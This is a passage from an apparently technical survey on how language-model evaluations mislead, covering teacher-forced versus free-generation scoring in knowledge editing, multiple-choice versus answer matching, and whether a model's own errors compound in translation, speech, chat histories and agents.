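The two tests differ in the prompt, the prefix, the grading and the point at which the answer ends. Yang and colleagues varied these separately on Llama-3-8b with 3,000 questions. Their results can be arranged so that each row changes one more thing and keeps the changes above it:

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 99.8% | 90.8% |
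| Task instructions in the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 41.2% | 83.8% |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 3.6% | 59.2% |
| Judge replaces position matching | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 0.3% | 48.2% |
| Model stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 0.0% | 10.8% |

Replacing teacher forcing lowers ROME's score by about 8 points and WISE's by about 25. Letting the model decide when to stop lowers them by a further 23 and 37 points, approximately. This change causes the largest drop for every method except GRACE, whose score was already low by then. GRACE's memory responds only to prompts very close to the original, so adding task instructions disabled it in most cases.

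The size of each loss depends on the other settings. Without task instructions, ROME lost less than 2 points when teacher forcing was removed, and FT-M lost none. But when the models were then allowed to stop on their own, ROME fell from 95.4% to 47.8% and FT-M from 100% to 20.2%. Either way, leaking the reference output's length mattered more than leaking its words.

Scoring a reference answer sets the answer's length in advance, because the score covers only the reference's tokens. If the reference has three tokens, the fourth token of the model's own answer has no effect on the score. The test therefore doesn't measure whether the model would stop after the third token, unless the tester adds an end marker to the reference and scores that too. Free generation also fails to test stopping if the tester cuts the output to the reference's length.

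The text after the cut can be bad. One question, about the first woman nominated to the upper house of India's parliament, had the target answer "Mary Kom". The edited model generated the right name first, then wrote that she was the first woman boxer to qualify for the Olympics. This answer gets full marks if it is cut after the name. Another edited model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd.

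A model that fails to stop may still have given the correct answer. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) follows the same testing protocol and prints the judge's instructions, under which an answer that repeats itself counts as incorrect. The last row of the table therefore probably mixes false statements with correct answers that run on. A user would mind both, but a repeated correct name is poor evidence that the edit failed to store the fact.

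### Facts that an edit should leave alone

An edit should also leave unrelated facts unchanged, which is called locality. Researchers often check locality with the same teacher-forced accuracy, measured on questions unrelated to the edit. Liu and colleagues tested this check on an unedited model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with 2,000 questions from ZsRE. A judge model found that the answers it generated agreed with the reference on only about 33% of the questions. Its teacher-forced accuracy was 40.6% on the questions where they agreed and 37.6% on the rest.

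Knowing the answer therefore added 3 points to the score. Most of the score seems to come from tokens that are easy to guess from the ones before them.

A stricter version of the check, which requires every token of the reference to be the model's first choice, has the opposite fault and passed only 0.5% of the questions that the model could answer. The rest failed because the model worded its answers differently from the reference, much as the translation systems in the previous section failed on "Ding" because the wording around it was unfamiliar.

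Teacher-forced accuracy can also miss large side effects. Liu and colleagues edited 2,000 facts at once with MEMIT and varied the setting that limits side effects. At the strongest setting, the most probable first token of the answer stayed the same for 82.6% of unrelated ZsRE questions. At the weakest, that share fell to 29.4%, but teacher-forced accuracy rose slightly, from 39.4% to 42.9%. With another method, RLEdit, the most probable first token changed for more than 98% of unrelated questions, yet accuracy fell only from 38.6% to 36.7%.

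They propose measuring how far the distribution of the first answer token shifts. This leaks none of the answer to the model, but it misses everything after the first token, and a different first token may only mean that the answer is worded differently. The measure is good for detecting side effects, but one still has to read the answers to learn how many unrelated ones have become wrong.

### Has practice changed?

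Some researchers have changed their tests. Ikram and colleagues judge free answers and put their teacher-forced results in an appendix. Two later papers report both kinds of result for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. They are *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026), which introduces a method called GLIME.

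| Study | Editing method | Teacher forcing | Free decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | None (unedited model) | 45.7% | 18.1% |
| Gu and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% |
| Gu and colleagues | RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% |
| Gu and colleagues | UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% |
| Jung and colleagues | AlphaEdit | 91.2% | 60.4% |
| Jung and colleagues | GLIME | 93.7% | 83.0% |

GLIME leads AlphaEdit by 2.5 points with teacher forcing and by 22.6 with free decoding. The same pattern appeared in the two translation systems that scored almost alike on ContraPro but wrote very different pronouns. But in the tests by Jung and colleagues, some editors that had almost completely failed with teacher forcing did slightly better with free decoding. One of them, a variant of ROME, went from 2.6% to 7.4%.

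Scores also depend on how free answers are graded. Gu and colleagues required an exact match to the reference. When a judge model graded the answers instead, AlphaEdit's score rose from 78.0% to 84.4%, while RLEdit's fell from 72.5% to 58.9%. A single figure for the effect of teacher forcing would not show these differences.

Some papers no longer use teacher forcing but still leak information about the target's length. In *HoReN*, Fang, Xie and Ran (2026) let the model write its own tokens but fix the output to the length of the target. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in blanked-out positions instead of writing from left to right. It also grades generated text, but sets the text's length to that of the longer of the old and new answers so that the same test works for both kinds of model.

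AlphaEdit's results on ZsRE differ widely between such tests. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Fang and colleagues report 98% after 1,000 edits. Ikram and colleagues, who let the model stop by itself, report 70.1% after 3,000 edits with a question-and-answer prompt and 48.1% with the bare question. Some of this gap comes from the number of edits, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the test. In September 2026, Jung and colleagues still described teacher forcing as the predominant practice.

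A test that lets a model write its own answer can still miss a shallow edit if it uses only the original question. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), editing methods changed a model's answer about the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited models also completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". All nine methods performed very poorly on such negated prompts, on all four datasets, though they would pass a test that used only the original question.

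### What "multiple choice" can mean

Edited models sometimes write the new answer but choose the old one from a list. In an example from Gu and colleagues, a model wrote "DC Universe", as the edit intended, but picked "New Gods" when given both options. RLEdit had made the new answers about 3,500 times as probable as the old ones on average, yet the models often failed to choose them. Gu and colleagues conclude that such edits only make the model imitate the target answer and leave its underlying memory in place. But listing the options puts the old answer in the prompt, which may itself make the model more likely to choose it.

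A multiple-choice question can be run in several ways, which differ in whether the model sees the options and whether it writes anything:

- **Full-answer likelihood.** The prompt contains only the question. The tester computes the probability of each complete answer and takes the highest.
- **Option letters.** The prompt lists the options, and the tester compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token.
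- **Written choice.** The prompt lists the options, and the model writes its choice, often after some reasoning.
- **Free answer.** The prompt contains only the question, and the model writes an answer that someone has to grade.

When a test scores the likelihood of full answers, different wordings of the same answer compete for probability, as Holtzman and colleagues described. For example, "USA" loses probability to "United States". Comparing the likelihoods of the option letters avoids this because each option has one short label.

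If the model has to answer immediately with a letter, comparing the probabilities of the letters is nearly the same test as having the model generate one. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark that asks for the morals of fables, compares the two methods and notes that they can differ only at temperatures above 0. At temperature 0, greedy decoding picks the most probable token, which is also the scorer's choice if it is one of the letters. If the model reasons first, its answer follows that reasoning, and the letter probabilities measured right after the question may no longer predict it.

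### Taking the options away

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, measured how often a model can pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this and tested it on items it had not trained on.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without the question | Guessing |
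|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 51% | 10% |

So the wrong options often differ from the right ones in ways unrelated to the question. Adding options doesn't necessarily help. MMLU-Pro extended MMLU from four options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the new ones, and the model's lead over guessing grew from 14 to 31 points.

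The experiment means that a correct choice is weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, but it doesn't prove that ordinary models rely on these clues. Without the fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that also sees the question may not use the clues.

Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching as an alternative. The model gets only the question and writes an answer. A second model gets the question, this answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than grading without a reference, which requires the second model to solve the problem too.

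They first tried it on difficult school mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, where a program can reliably check a written answer. The answers came from Qwen2.5-7B. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Test | Options shown? | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|---|
| Full-answer likelihood | no | 0.07 |
| Standard multiple choice | all together | 0.26 |
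| Judging each option as true or false | one at a time | 0.43 |
| Free answer, judged without a reference by DeepSeek-V3 | no | 0.72 |
| Free answer, matched to the reference by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 | no | 0.97 |

In standard multiple choice, 85% of the disagreement came from problems that the model got right with the options and wrong without them. Judging the options one at a time gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it often misjudged whether the model had solved a particular problem (π was only 0.43).

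The comparison favours answer matching in one respect, because the program and the matcher both grade the same free answer, whereas multiple choice requires a new response to a different prompt. The 0.97 shows that the matcher grades well, and the 0.26 shows that a model's success with options is a poor guide to what it writes without them, though not that multiple choice measures nothing.

When answers were in words, people had to grade them. Chandak and colleagues kept 493 questions from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Two people had agreed that each question could be answered without the options and had only one correct answer. Recent models used as matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Multiple choice again agreed with the human grader much less.

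The choice of test also changed how the models ranked. Among 17 models, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku moved up when they had to write their answers. DeepSeek's R1-Distill Llama 70B and Google's Gemma 3 27B dropped considerably on MMLU-Pro, as did Meta's Llama 4 Scout on GPQA-Diamond. Scores on GPQA-Diamond fell by more than 20 points across the models, and the best score was 60%. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so that score doesn't show what current models can do. The filtering removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics, so the new rankings may not hold for the full benchmarks.

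### Are the options to blame, or the scoring?

In this experiment's standard multiple-choice test, the model writes a response, usually attempting the problem first and then looking for its result among the options. This is not a scoring test. Since the model writes its answer whether or not it sees the options, the difference between 0.26 and 0.97 can't come from reading probabilities instead of text. The two conditions differ in whether the model sees the options, apart from the advantage that the matcher has from grading the same answer.

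Full-answer likelihood hides the options from the model, yet its agreement is the lowest of all, so hiding the options isn't enough to fix a scoring test. One likely reason is that the probability is measured straight after the question, before the model can reason. Chandak and colleagues note that modern models owe part of their ability to working through a problem in writing. The result comes from one model on mathematics, where such working matters most, and the gap might be much smaller for questions that need only recall.

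The same distinction explains why two studies seem to disagree about how much computation free-form answers require. *Survey Response Generation* (2025), which compares ways of simulating answers to opinion surveys, found that generating free-form answers takes orders of magnitude more computing time than reading token probabilities. Chandak and colleagues found that free-form answers require no more computation than multiple choice. But models also generate text in their multiple-choice test, and they wrote more when they saw options because they went back over the list when their own answer wasn't on it.

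### Bias, values and safety

Scoring and generation can agree. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling models that they were, for instance, female, Hispanic or a refugee changed their accuracy on 1,800 exam questions from MMLU. In the main experiment, four models answered by generating a letter. Of 720 comparisons between these personas, only 5 showed a significant difference, and 2 remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

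They then tested Llama 3.1 8B both by having it generate the letter and by comparing the likelihoods of the four letters. There was almost no effect with either method, and the only significant comparison was among the generated answers. The likelihood scores also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.013, compared with 0.020 for the generated answers. One would expect the two methods to agree here, since the model saw the options in both conditions and had no room to reason.

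Despite this agreement, the models could still be biased. When Sorokovikova and colleagues asked four models what salary a user should request in a job negotiation, 111 of 400 comparisons between personas (27.8%) differed significantly. The models often suggested substantially lower figures for women than for men. Changing the task revealed far more bias than changing from likelihood to generation. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (2025) measures bias in short stories that models write. The ten models it tested produced neutral stories in only 54% to 69% of English cases.

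There is a reasonable case for reading probabilities when the questions are about values. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does so because the same prompt then gives the same probabilities every time. With human participants, researchers have to estimate such probabilities from repeated choices. If the aim is to check whether a model's preferences are consistent, removing the randomness of sampling makes the test more precise. But the wording of the prompt still affects the results, and the probabilities describe only an immediate choice.

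*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) compares six models' ratings with their open answers. For the ratings, the researchers take the log-probabilities of the tokens "1" to "5" and rescale them to add up to 1. For the open answers, they draw five responses per question, and GPT-4.1 sorts each into one of the same five categories. In a sample of 100 responses, only 4 of GPT-4.1's ratings were two or more points away from either human rater's.

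Putting both kinds of answer on one scale makes them comparable, but rescaling the digits' probabilities to sum to 1 can hide a refusal. Suppose a model gives the five digits a total probability of 0.02 and puts the rest on refusals. If "4" has a probability of 0.015, the rescaled distribution shows a 75% preference for "4", although the model would almost never write that digit. The open responses are also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, while the ratings use probabilities with no temperature adjustment, so any difference between the two may partly reflect the sampling temperature.

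Direct comparisons for safety questions seem to be rarer. They would be useful because, in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a scoring test on the pairs of refusals could have shown improvement while the model complied with more unsafe requests.

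## Do a model's own mistakes make its later output worse?

A model's mistakes badly damage its later output in some tasks and do almost no harm in others. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) reports that 33% of a system's translations in unfamiliar fields were fluent but unrelated to the source. Training the system on its own samples cut this to 26%. But in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a language model continuing encyclopedia articles did only about 1% worse after its own text than after real text.

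### Exposure bias and ordinary accumulation

A long text contains more errors than a short one even if no error causes another. If a model picks a wrong token 1% of the time, it will make about one error in a 100-token text and ten in a 1,000-token text. Exposure bias, the mismatch between training on reference prefixes and generating from the model's own, matters only if it raises the error count above this baseline, which happens when the model chooses worse after its own text than after the reference text. In *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) distinguish exposure bias from error propagation, the build-up of errors that may result from exposure bias.

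*DistillLens* (2026), a paper on distillation, measures the excess with a formula adapted from Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. The teacher's next-token distribution counts as correct, and the error at a step is the student's divergence from it. Let R(l) be the total error over l steps when the student writes the prefix, and ε(l) the average error per step when the teacher writes it. Then

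excess error = [R(l) − l × ε(l)] / [l × ε(l)] × 100%

Suppose a student has an average error of 0.1 per step when it continues from the teacher's text. At that rate, its errors add up to 10 over 100 steps. If the total is 13 when the student continues from its own text, the excess is 30%.

*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) compares the two totals for a distilled model that handles both images and text, and finds that the gap between them grows as the output gets longer. But the gap would grow even if the model's own prefix made every step worse by the same small amount, so this doesn't prove that errors lead to further errors. Testing for that requires dividing the gap by the output's length to see whether the average gap per step also grows.

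A scoring test can't detect the extra errors a model makes after its own mistakes, because the test always supplies the prefix from the reference output. Arora and colleagues make this criticism of perplexity, and they report that errors accumulate during generation and lower the quality of the text.

### What one error can cost

Take a model with an error rate of 0.01 per step and a text of 100 steps. If the errors are independent, the expected number of errors is 100 × 0.01 = 1. Now suppose that the first error ruins every later step. Step t is then right only if the model has made no error up to that point, which has a probability of 0.99ᵗ. The expected number of wrong steps is

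(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

In both cases, about 63% of texts contain at least one error, so counting flawless texts can't distinguish the two cases. One has to look at what happens after the first error.

Most real cases should lie in between. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes long runs by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, as moving between a clean state, a contaminated state and final failure. Under this description, whether an agent avoids final failure over a long run depends mainly on how often it detects an error and recovers. A simpler version with only the first two states gives the following numbers. At each step, a model in the clean state moves to the contaminated state with probability 0.01, and a model in the contaminated state returns to the clean state with the probability in the first column.

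| Chance of recovery at each step | Wrong steps in 100 | Wrong steps in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (independent errors) | 1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 90 |
| 0 (no recovery) | 37 | 901 |

If a model has even a 10% chance of recovering from its mistakes at each step, a text ten times as long has about ten times as many wrong steps, compared with 24 times as many if the model never recovers.

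The worst case comes from imitation learning, in which a system learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. In text generation, the expert is the writer of the reference and each action is the choice of a token. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound, with a bound on the damage that grows with the square of the length. One can derive it in three steps:

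1. Let ε be the learner's average error rate per step in situations that the expert reached, and T the number of steps. The chance that the first error occurs at a given step is at most the error rate at that step.
2. An error at step t can spoil that step and all the steps after it, which is at most T steps.
3. Adding up the T steps gives an expected damage of at most T × ε × T = εT².

In the example, εT² is 100, well above the exact value of 37. Counting only the steps from each possible first error onward gives 0.01 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 50.5. The quadratic growth is clearer when errors are rarer. At an error rate of 0.001 and without recovery, going from 100 steps to 200 raises the expected number of wrong steps from 4.9 to 18.8, almost four times as many.

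The bound assumes that the learner never recovers, which may be true even if recovery is possible. A car that drifts towards the edge of the road can be steered back, but a learner that has only seen recordings from the middle of the road has never seen how. (Data aggregation, proposed in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), adds such situations to the training data, and the next section describes it.)

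### Does ordinary training avoid the quadratic penalty?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) note in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that Ross and Bagnell constructed a three-state task in which the damage grows as fast as the worst case allows. But the paper's own results show that a learner can often avoid this growth without practising on its own mistakes, provided it trains with the log loss. This loss is the negative log-probability of the expert's actions, and it is also the usual training objective for language models.

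For example, suppose each prompt has only one correct text and the log loss of that whole text is 0.05. The model writes that text with probability e^(−0.05), or about 0.95, so it departs from it in about 5% of runs. Even if every departure ruins all T steps, the expected damage is at most 0.05 × T, which grows in proportion to the text's length, not its square. Foster and colleagues prove that the number of training examples needed to keep departures to a given rate doesn't have to grow with the length. Their proof assumes that the same network makes the choice at every step, that some setting of this network matches the expert exactly, and that the range of possible settings doesn't grow with the length.

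This result is consistent with the example above. A model with an error rate of 0.01 at every step still departs from the reference in 63% of 100-step texts, but enough training on complete texts can lower that share, however long the texts are.

The quadratic penalty can return if the expert's actions vary, unless a single deviation does limited harm. Human writing varies a great deal, since the same prefix can have many good continuations. We therefore can't tell from the theory whether the penalty applies to language models without evidence on how much harm a deviation does. Foster and colleagues saw that the damage did not grow with length in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Performance was also largely independent of length in a simplified test of language generation, though they call those results more nuanced.

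He et al. question whether teacher forcing is biased. Minimising the log loss on real text is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from real text to the model's samples, which measures how much the two distributions differ. A model that learned the distribution perfectly would have no exposure bias, because its own prefixes would be distributed just like real ones. But actual models are imperfect, and the argument covers only unmodified sampling. Beam search favours particular texts, so its prefixes can differ from real ones even with a perfect model.

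Some researchers still hold the pessimistic view. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) write in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that under teacher forcing "the model never learns to recover from failure". They cite Foster and colleagues for the claim that errors grow faster than the output length, although that work is mainly about when errors don't grow that fast. They argue for their view but don't measure how often models recover.

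### Recovery in open-ended text

He et al. measured whether a model's errors compound. They trained a transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article. The next 20 to 60 tokens came either from the real article or from the model, and the model then wrote 20 more. If errors compounded, the advantage of real text should have grown as this middle part got longer. At every length, real text improved the continuation by less than 1% more than the model's own text did, on all five automatic measures of quality and diversity.

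Human raters saw little difference either. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated the continuations' quality 0.02 to 0.04 points higher after real text than after the model's own text. They rated how well the continuations fitted the preceding text 0.11 to 0.13 points higher. Part of this second difference comes from the prefixes themselves, since a continuation can hardly fit a poor prefix well. Neither difference clearly grew with prefix length.

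The researchers also deliberately damaged real prefixes. Shuffling the words lowered the quality of the continuation by 6% to 10%, and replacing 30% of the tokens with random ones lowered it by about 10%. So a bad enough prefix harms the output, but the model's own text was far better than these prefixes. The harm from shuffling also faded as the model generated more text, which He and colleagues call self-recovery.

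He and colleagues also construct a tiny model with strong exposure bias. In their example, half of all real texts begin with A and half with B. The model predicts the second token perfectly after B but with an error of 0.4 after A, and it begins 90% of its own texts with A. Its average error is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 after real first tokens and 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 after its own, which is 1.8 times as high. They think training is unlikely to produce such a model, because a model that predicts better after B has probably seen more texts that begin with B and should write B more often.

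Yet one of Post and Junczys-Dowmunt's translation systems was much worse at choosing German pronouns when the preceding text was its own wording rather than the reference's. The task was different, though, and the training data probably contained machine translations.

Recovery also means something weaker in open-ended text. A model that gives a pilot the wrong birthplace and then writes fluent sentences about his career has recovered by these measures, although the article is still wrong. He et al. acknowledge that a model that ignored its prefix altogether would have no exposure bias and easily pass their test.

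### Translation in familiar and unfamiliar fields

A translation has to match its source, so researchers can check whether errors spread. The ends of machine translations tend to be worse than the beginnings, and many researchers blamed error propagation. Wu and colleagues tested this by training some systems to write translations from the last word to the first. If error propagation caused the decline, the left half of these translations should have been worse, because the systems wrote it last. The left half was still better in German-to-English, English-to-German and English-to-Chinese translation.

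In Japanese translations the right half was better, again whether the model wrote left to right or right to left. Wu and colleagues attribute this to sentence structure. They argue that the main part of a sentence is easier to predict than the details, and it tends to come before them in English and after them in Japanese.

They also let the systems translate with the reference's earlier words as the prefix. These are the gains in BLEU, compared with ordinary translation:

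| Translation | Direction of writing | Half written first | Half written second |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | left to right | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| German to English | right to left | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| English to German | left to right | 1.53 | 1.76 |
| English to German | right to left | 1.92 | 3.60 |
| English to Chinese | left to right | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| English to Chinese | right to left | 1.77 | 2.82 |

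The half written second always gained more from the reference's prefix, and Wu and colleagues conclude that error propagation exists but that its role is "overstated". For English to German, written left to right, the left half scored 1.30 points higher than the right in ordinary translation and still 1.07 points higher with the reference's prefix. For English to Chinese, this gap fell from 1.50 to 0.56 points, so propagated errors may explain more than half of the decline there.

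Even these gains probably exaggerate how much a model's own mistakes harm its later output. Giving the system the reference's earlier words keeps its own errors from affecting later words, but it also shows which of several good wordings the reference uses, and matching that wording raises the BLEU score.

These systems translated the kind of text they had trained on, but Wang and Sennrich trained a German-to-English system on medical text and tested it on computing, law, the Koran and film subtitles. It translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We have found him") as "Do not pass it", and a verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines". Two native German speakers rated samples of the translations. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source.

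| Training | Beam width 1 | Beam width 4 | Beam width 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| Ordinary, then on its own samples | 24% | 26% | 32% |

In medical text, the first system hallucinated in only 1% of cases, and the extra training left quality almost unchanged (a BLEU score of 58.8, compared with 58.9 without it). In the other fields, the extra training raised the score from 11.2 to 12.0, so a developer who tested only on medical text would have missed the benefit.

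To find out how hallucinations persist, Wang and Sennrich scored the reference translations of sentences from the unfamiliar fields. They also scored random medical sentences of the same length as if they were translations of the same sources. The references had clearly higher probabilities only for the first few tokens. After that, tokens in the random medical sentences were about as probable as those in the references. So once the system has begun to write the wrong sentence, the later tokens do little to make that sentence less probable than the reference. With medical sources, the first tokens of the reference had a much larger advantage, and a hallucination was less likely to start.

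The same probabilities explain why wide beams make hallucination worse. Like the empty translation, an unrelated sentence has an improbable beginning that only a wide beam is likely to keep. Its later tokens are more probable and can make up for that beginning. The table shows that training on the system's own samples reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

The drop from 33% to 26% is an inexact measure of the effect of exposure bias, because Wang and Sennrich's method, minimum risk training (explained in a later section), also rewards whole translations for resembling the reference. That reward could account for part of the drop. Wang and Sennrich consider exposure bias only partly to blame.

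Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much the source sentence and the prefix each influence every predicted token in similar systems, as shares that add up to 1. When they supplied a prefix from an unrelated sentence, the source's share dropped sharply at all later positions, even if the prefix was only one token long. When the system continued from its own translation, the source's share was higher than after a human reference, perhaps because the system's own wording is simpler.

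A model's own text therefore becomes harmful only when it no longer reflects the source, because the system then relies on the source even less. Reliance on the source increased with minimum risk training, with training that replaced 10% of the earlier target tokens with random ones, and with training on more sentence pairs.

### Speech and search

Errors can do more harm when the model predicts several tokens at once. In *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens*, Della Libera, Subakan and Ravanelli (2025) trained models to remove noise from recorded speech. The models output several sound tokens for each moment, so the chance that at least one is wrong is higher than with text. The researchers measured how many words a speech recogniser transcribed differently in the cleaned-up recording and the original clean one.

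| Sound tokens | Clean speech as prefix | Model's own output as prefix | Own output, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec | 18.3% | 37.5% | 24.0% |
| DAC | 27.3% | 56.0% | 31.7% |
| WavLM | 20.8% | 27.7% | 22.8% |

The error rate roughly doubled for EnCodec and DAC when the models continued from their own output instead of a clean prefix. It rose less for WavLM, whose tokens mainly capture what the speaker says rather than how it sounds. Some of the difference would remain for any model, because a clean prefix contains part of the answer. But most of the gap disappeared after the final rounds of training without teacher forcing, so it came largely from the models' lack of training on their own errors.

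In a task with few steps, exposure bias may hardly matter. Hu and Ji (2026), in *S2LMR*, trained a search program that finds passages in a long document one at a time, using each to look for the next. It trained only on correct earlier passages but worked from its own choices when tested. On a task that requires three passages, it still found exactly the right ones more than 95% of the time in documents of up to 10 million tokens.

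### Wrong answers in the history

Chat models face a version of the problem at the level of whole answers, because their earlier answers remain in the conversation. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it completes t steps without error with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive from this the number of steps H at which the success rate falls to s:

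H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of 50%, the formula gives about 69 steps if p is 0.99 and 693 if p is 0.999. It assumes that p stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that p doesn't.

Their task was deliberately simple. The model gets a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up its number and adds that to a running sum. Most of the models they tested made almost no errors in the first turn. But by turn 15, Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, had made an error in more than half of its runs.

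The accuracy of single turns also fell. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous sum, even if that sum was already wrong. An error carried forward didn't count again, so the decline meant the models were making new errors more often.

The longer conversation alone could have caused this. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were correct, many models were less accurate than at the first turn, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

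Increasing model size reduced the harm from length but not from errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they still got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are continuing the text in the most likely way, as they were trained to do. On this explanation, another wrong answer is a likely continuation after many wrong answers, so better prediction would not prevent it. This differs from the usual account of exposure bias, in which a model does badly because it has never seen such a prefix.

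The effect was largely absent in reasoning models. When the Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern, and the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models without reasoning. Prompting them to check their answers or to work step by step did not fully solve the problem.

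A follow-up shows that one error can make later output wrong without making new errors more frequent. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, a ledger of 400 records. For each record, the model had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and check whether the code had appeared before. The count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised the model's count by ten at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 20 steps later.

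The model kept adding one correctly, so it made no further errors by the measure of Sinha and colleagues, but every later answer was wrong compared with the true count, as in the case without recovery. When Serval put the true count before each new record, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

Errors can also become more frequent for reasons unrelated to earlier errors. In the same ledger, the rate at which the model made its first mistake about whether a code was a repeat rose from 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. In the later errors, the model mainly failed to recognize repeats of codes from long before or mistook new codes for old ones. The task had become harder by then because the model had more codes to remember.

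### Conversations and agents

In a more realistic conversation, the effect depended on the prompt. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models in the role of an air traffic controller, with either their own earlier replies or the real controller's in the history. Averaged over all prompts, the real history increased overlap with the real replies, measured by ROUGE-L, by only 0.010, and the difference was not statistically significant. With light prompts, the choice of history made no visible difference. With one overloaded prompt, the models' replies drifted away from the real ones within ten turns and never recovered, while a real history kept them steady over all 36 turns.

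Another measure, which counts matching single words, improved for all nine models when they had the real history. A judge's overall rating fell slightly, but not significantly. A history in the right style may have helped the models imitate the controller's vocabulary without improving their replies.

It is hard to tell whether an agent's errors cause further errors, because difficult tasks produce more errors anyway. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison that holds the model and the task fixed. After an agent departed from the usual sequence of tool calls, the chance that its next call would also depart was 22.7 percentage points higher.

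*The Cost of Failure* (2026) inserts failed actions into an agent's history, or deletes them, while leaving the actual situation unchanged. One such intervention on simulated household tasks lowered the success rate by 4.7 points in one setting and 4.3 in another. This effect is much smaller than that of a mistake that ruins the run, but it comes from the record of the failure alone.

An agent's mistake can also change the world it works in, for instance by deleting a file. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) points out that the evidence for self-conditioning comes from made-up histories that involve no such world. As its title states, removing the error from the record does harm if the error's effects remain. The agent then lacks the information it needs to repair them.

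### When the effect is large

Mistakes do the most harm when the model has only its own output to correct them with. Serval's counter is the clearest example, since the true count appeared only in the model's earlier answers, and a reminder corrected the count almost at once. A translation system always has the source sentence, but in an unfamiliar field it uses that sentence poorly and hallucinates far more often than in the field it trained on. By contrast, the encyclopedia model had no correct answer to return to and only had to produce plausible text again, so its errors did little harm by the measures He and colleagues used.

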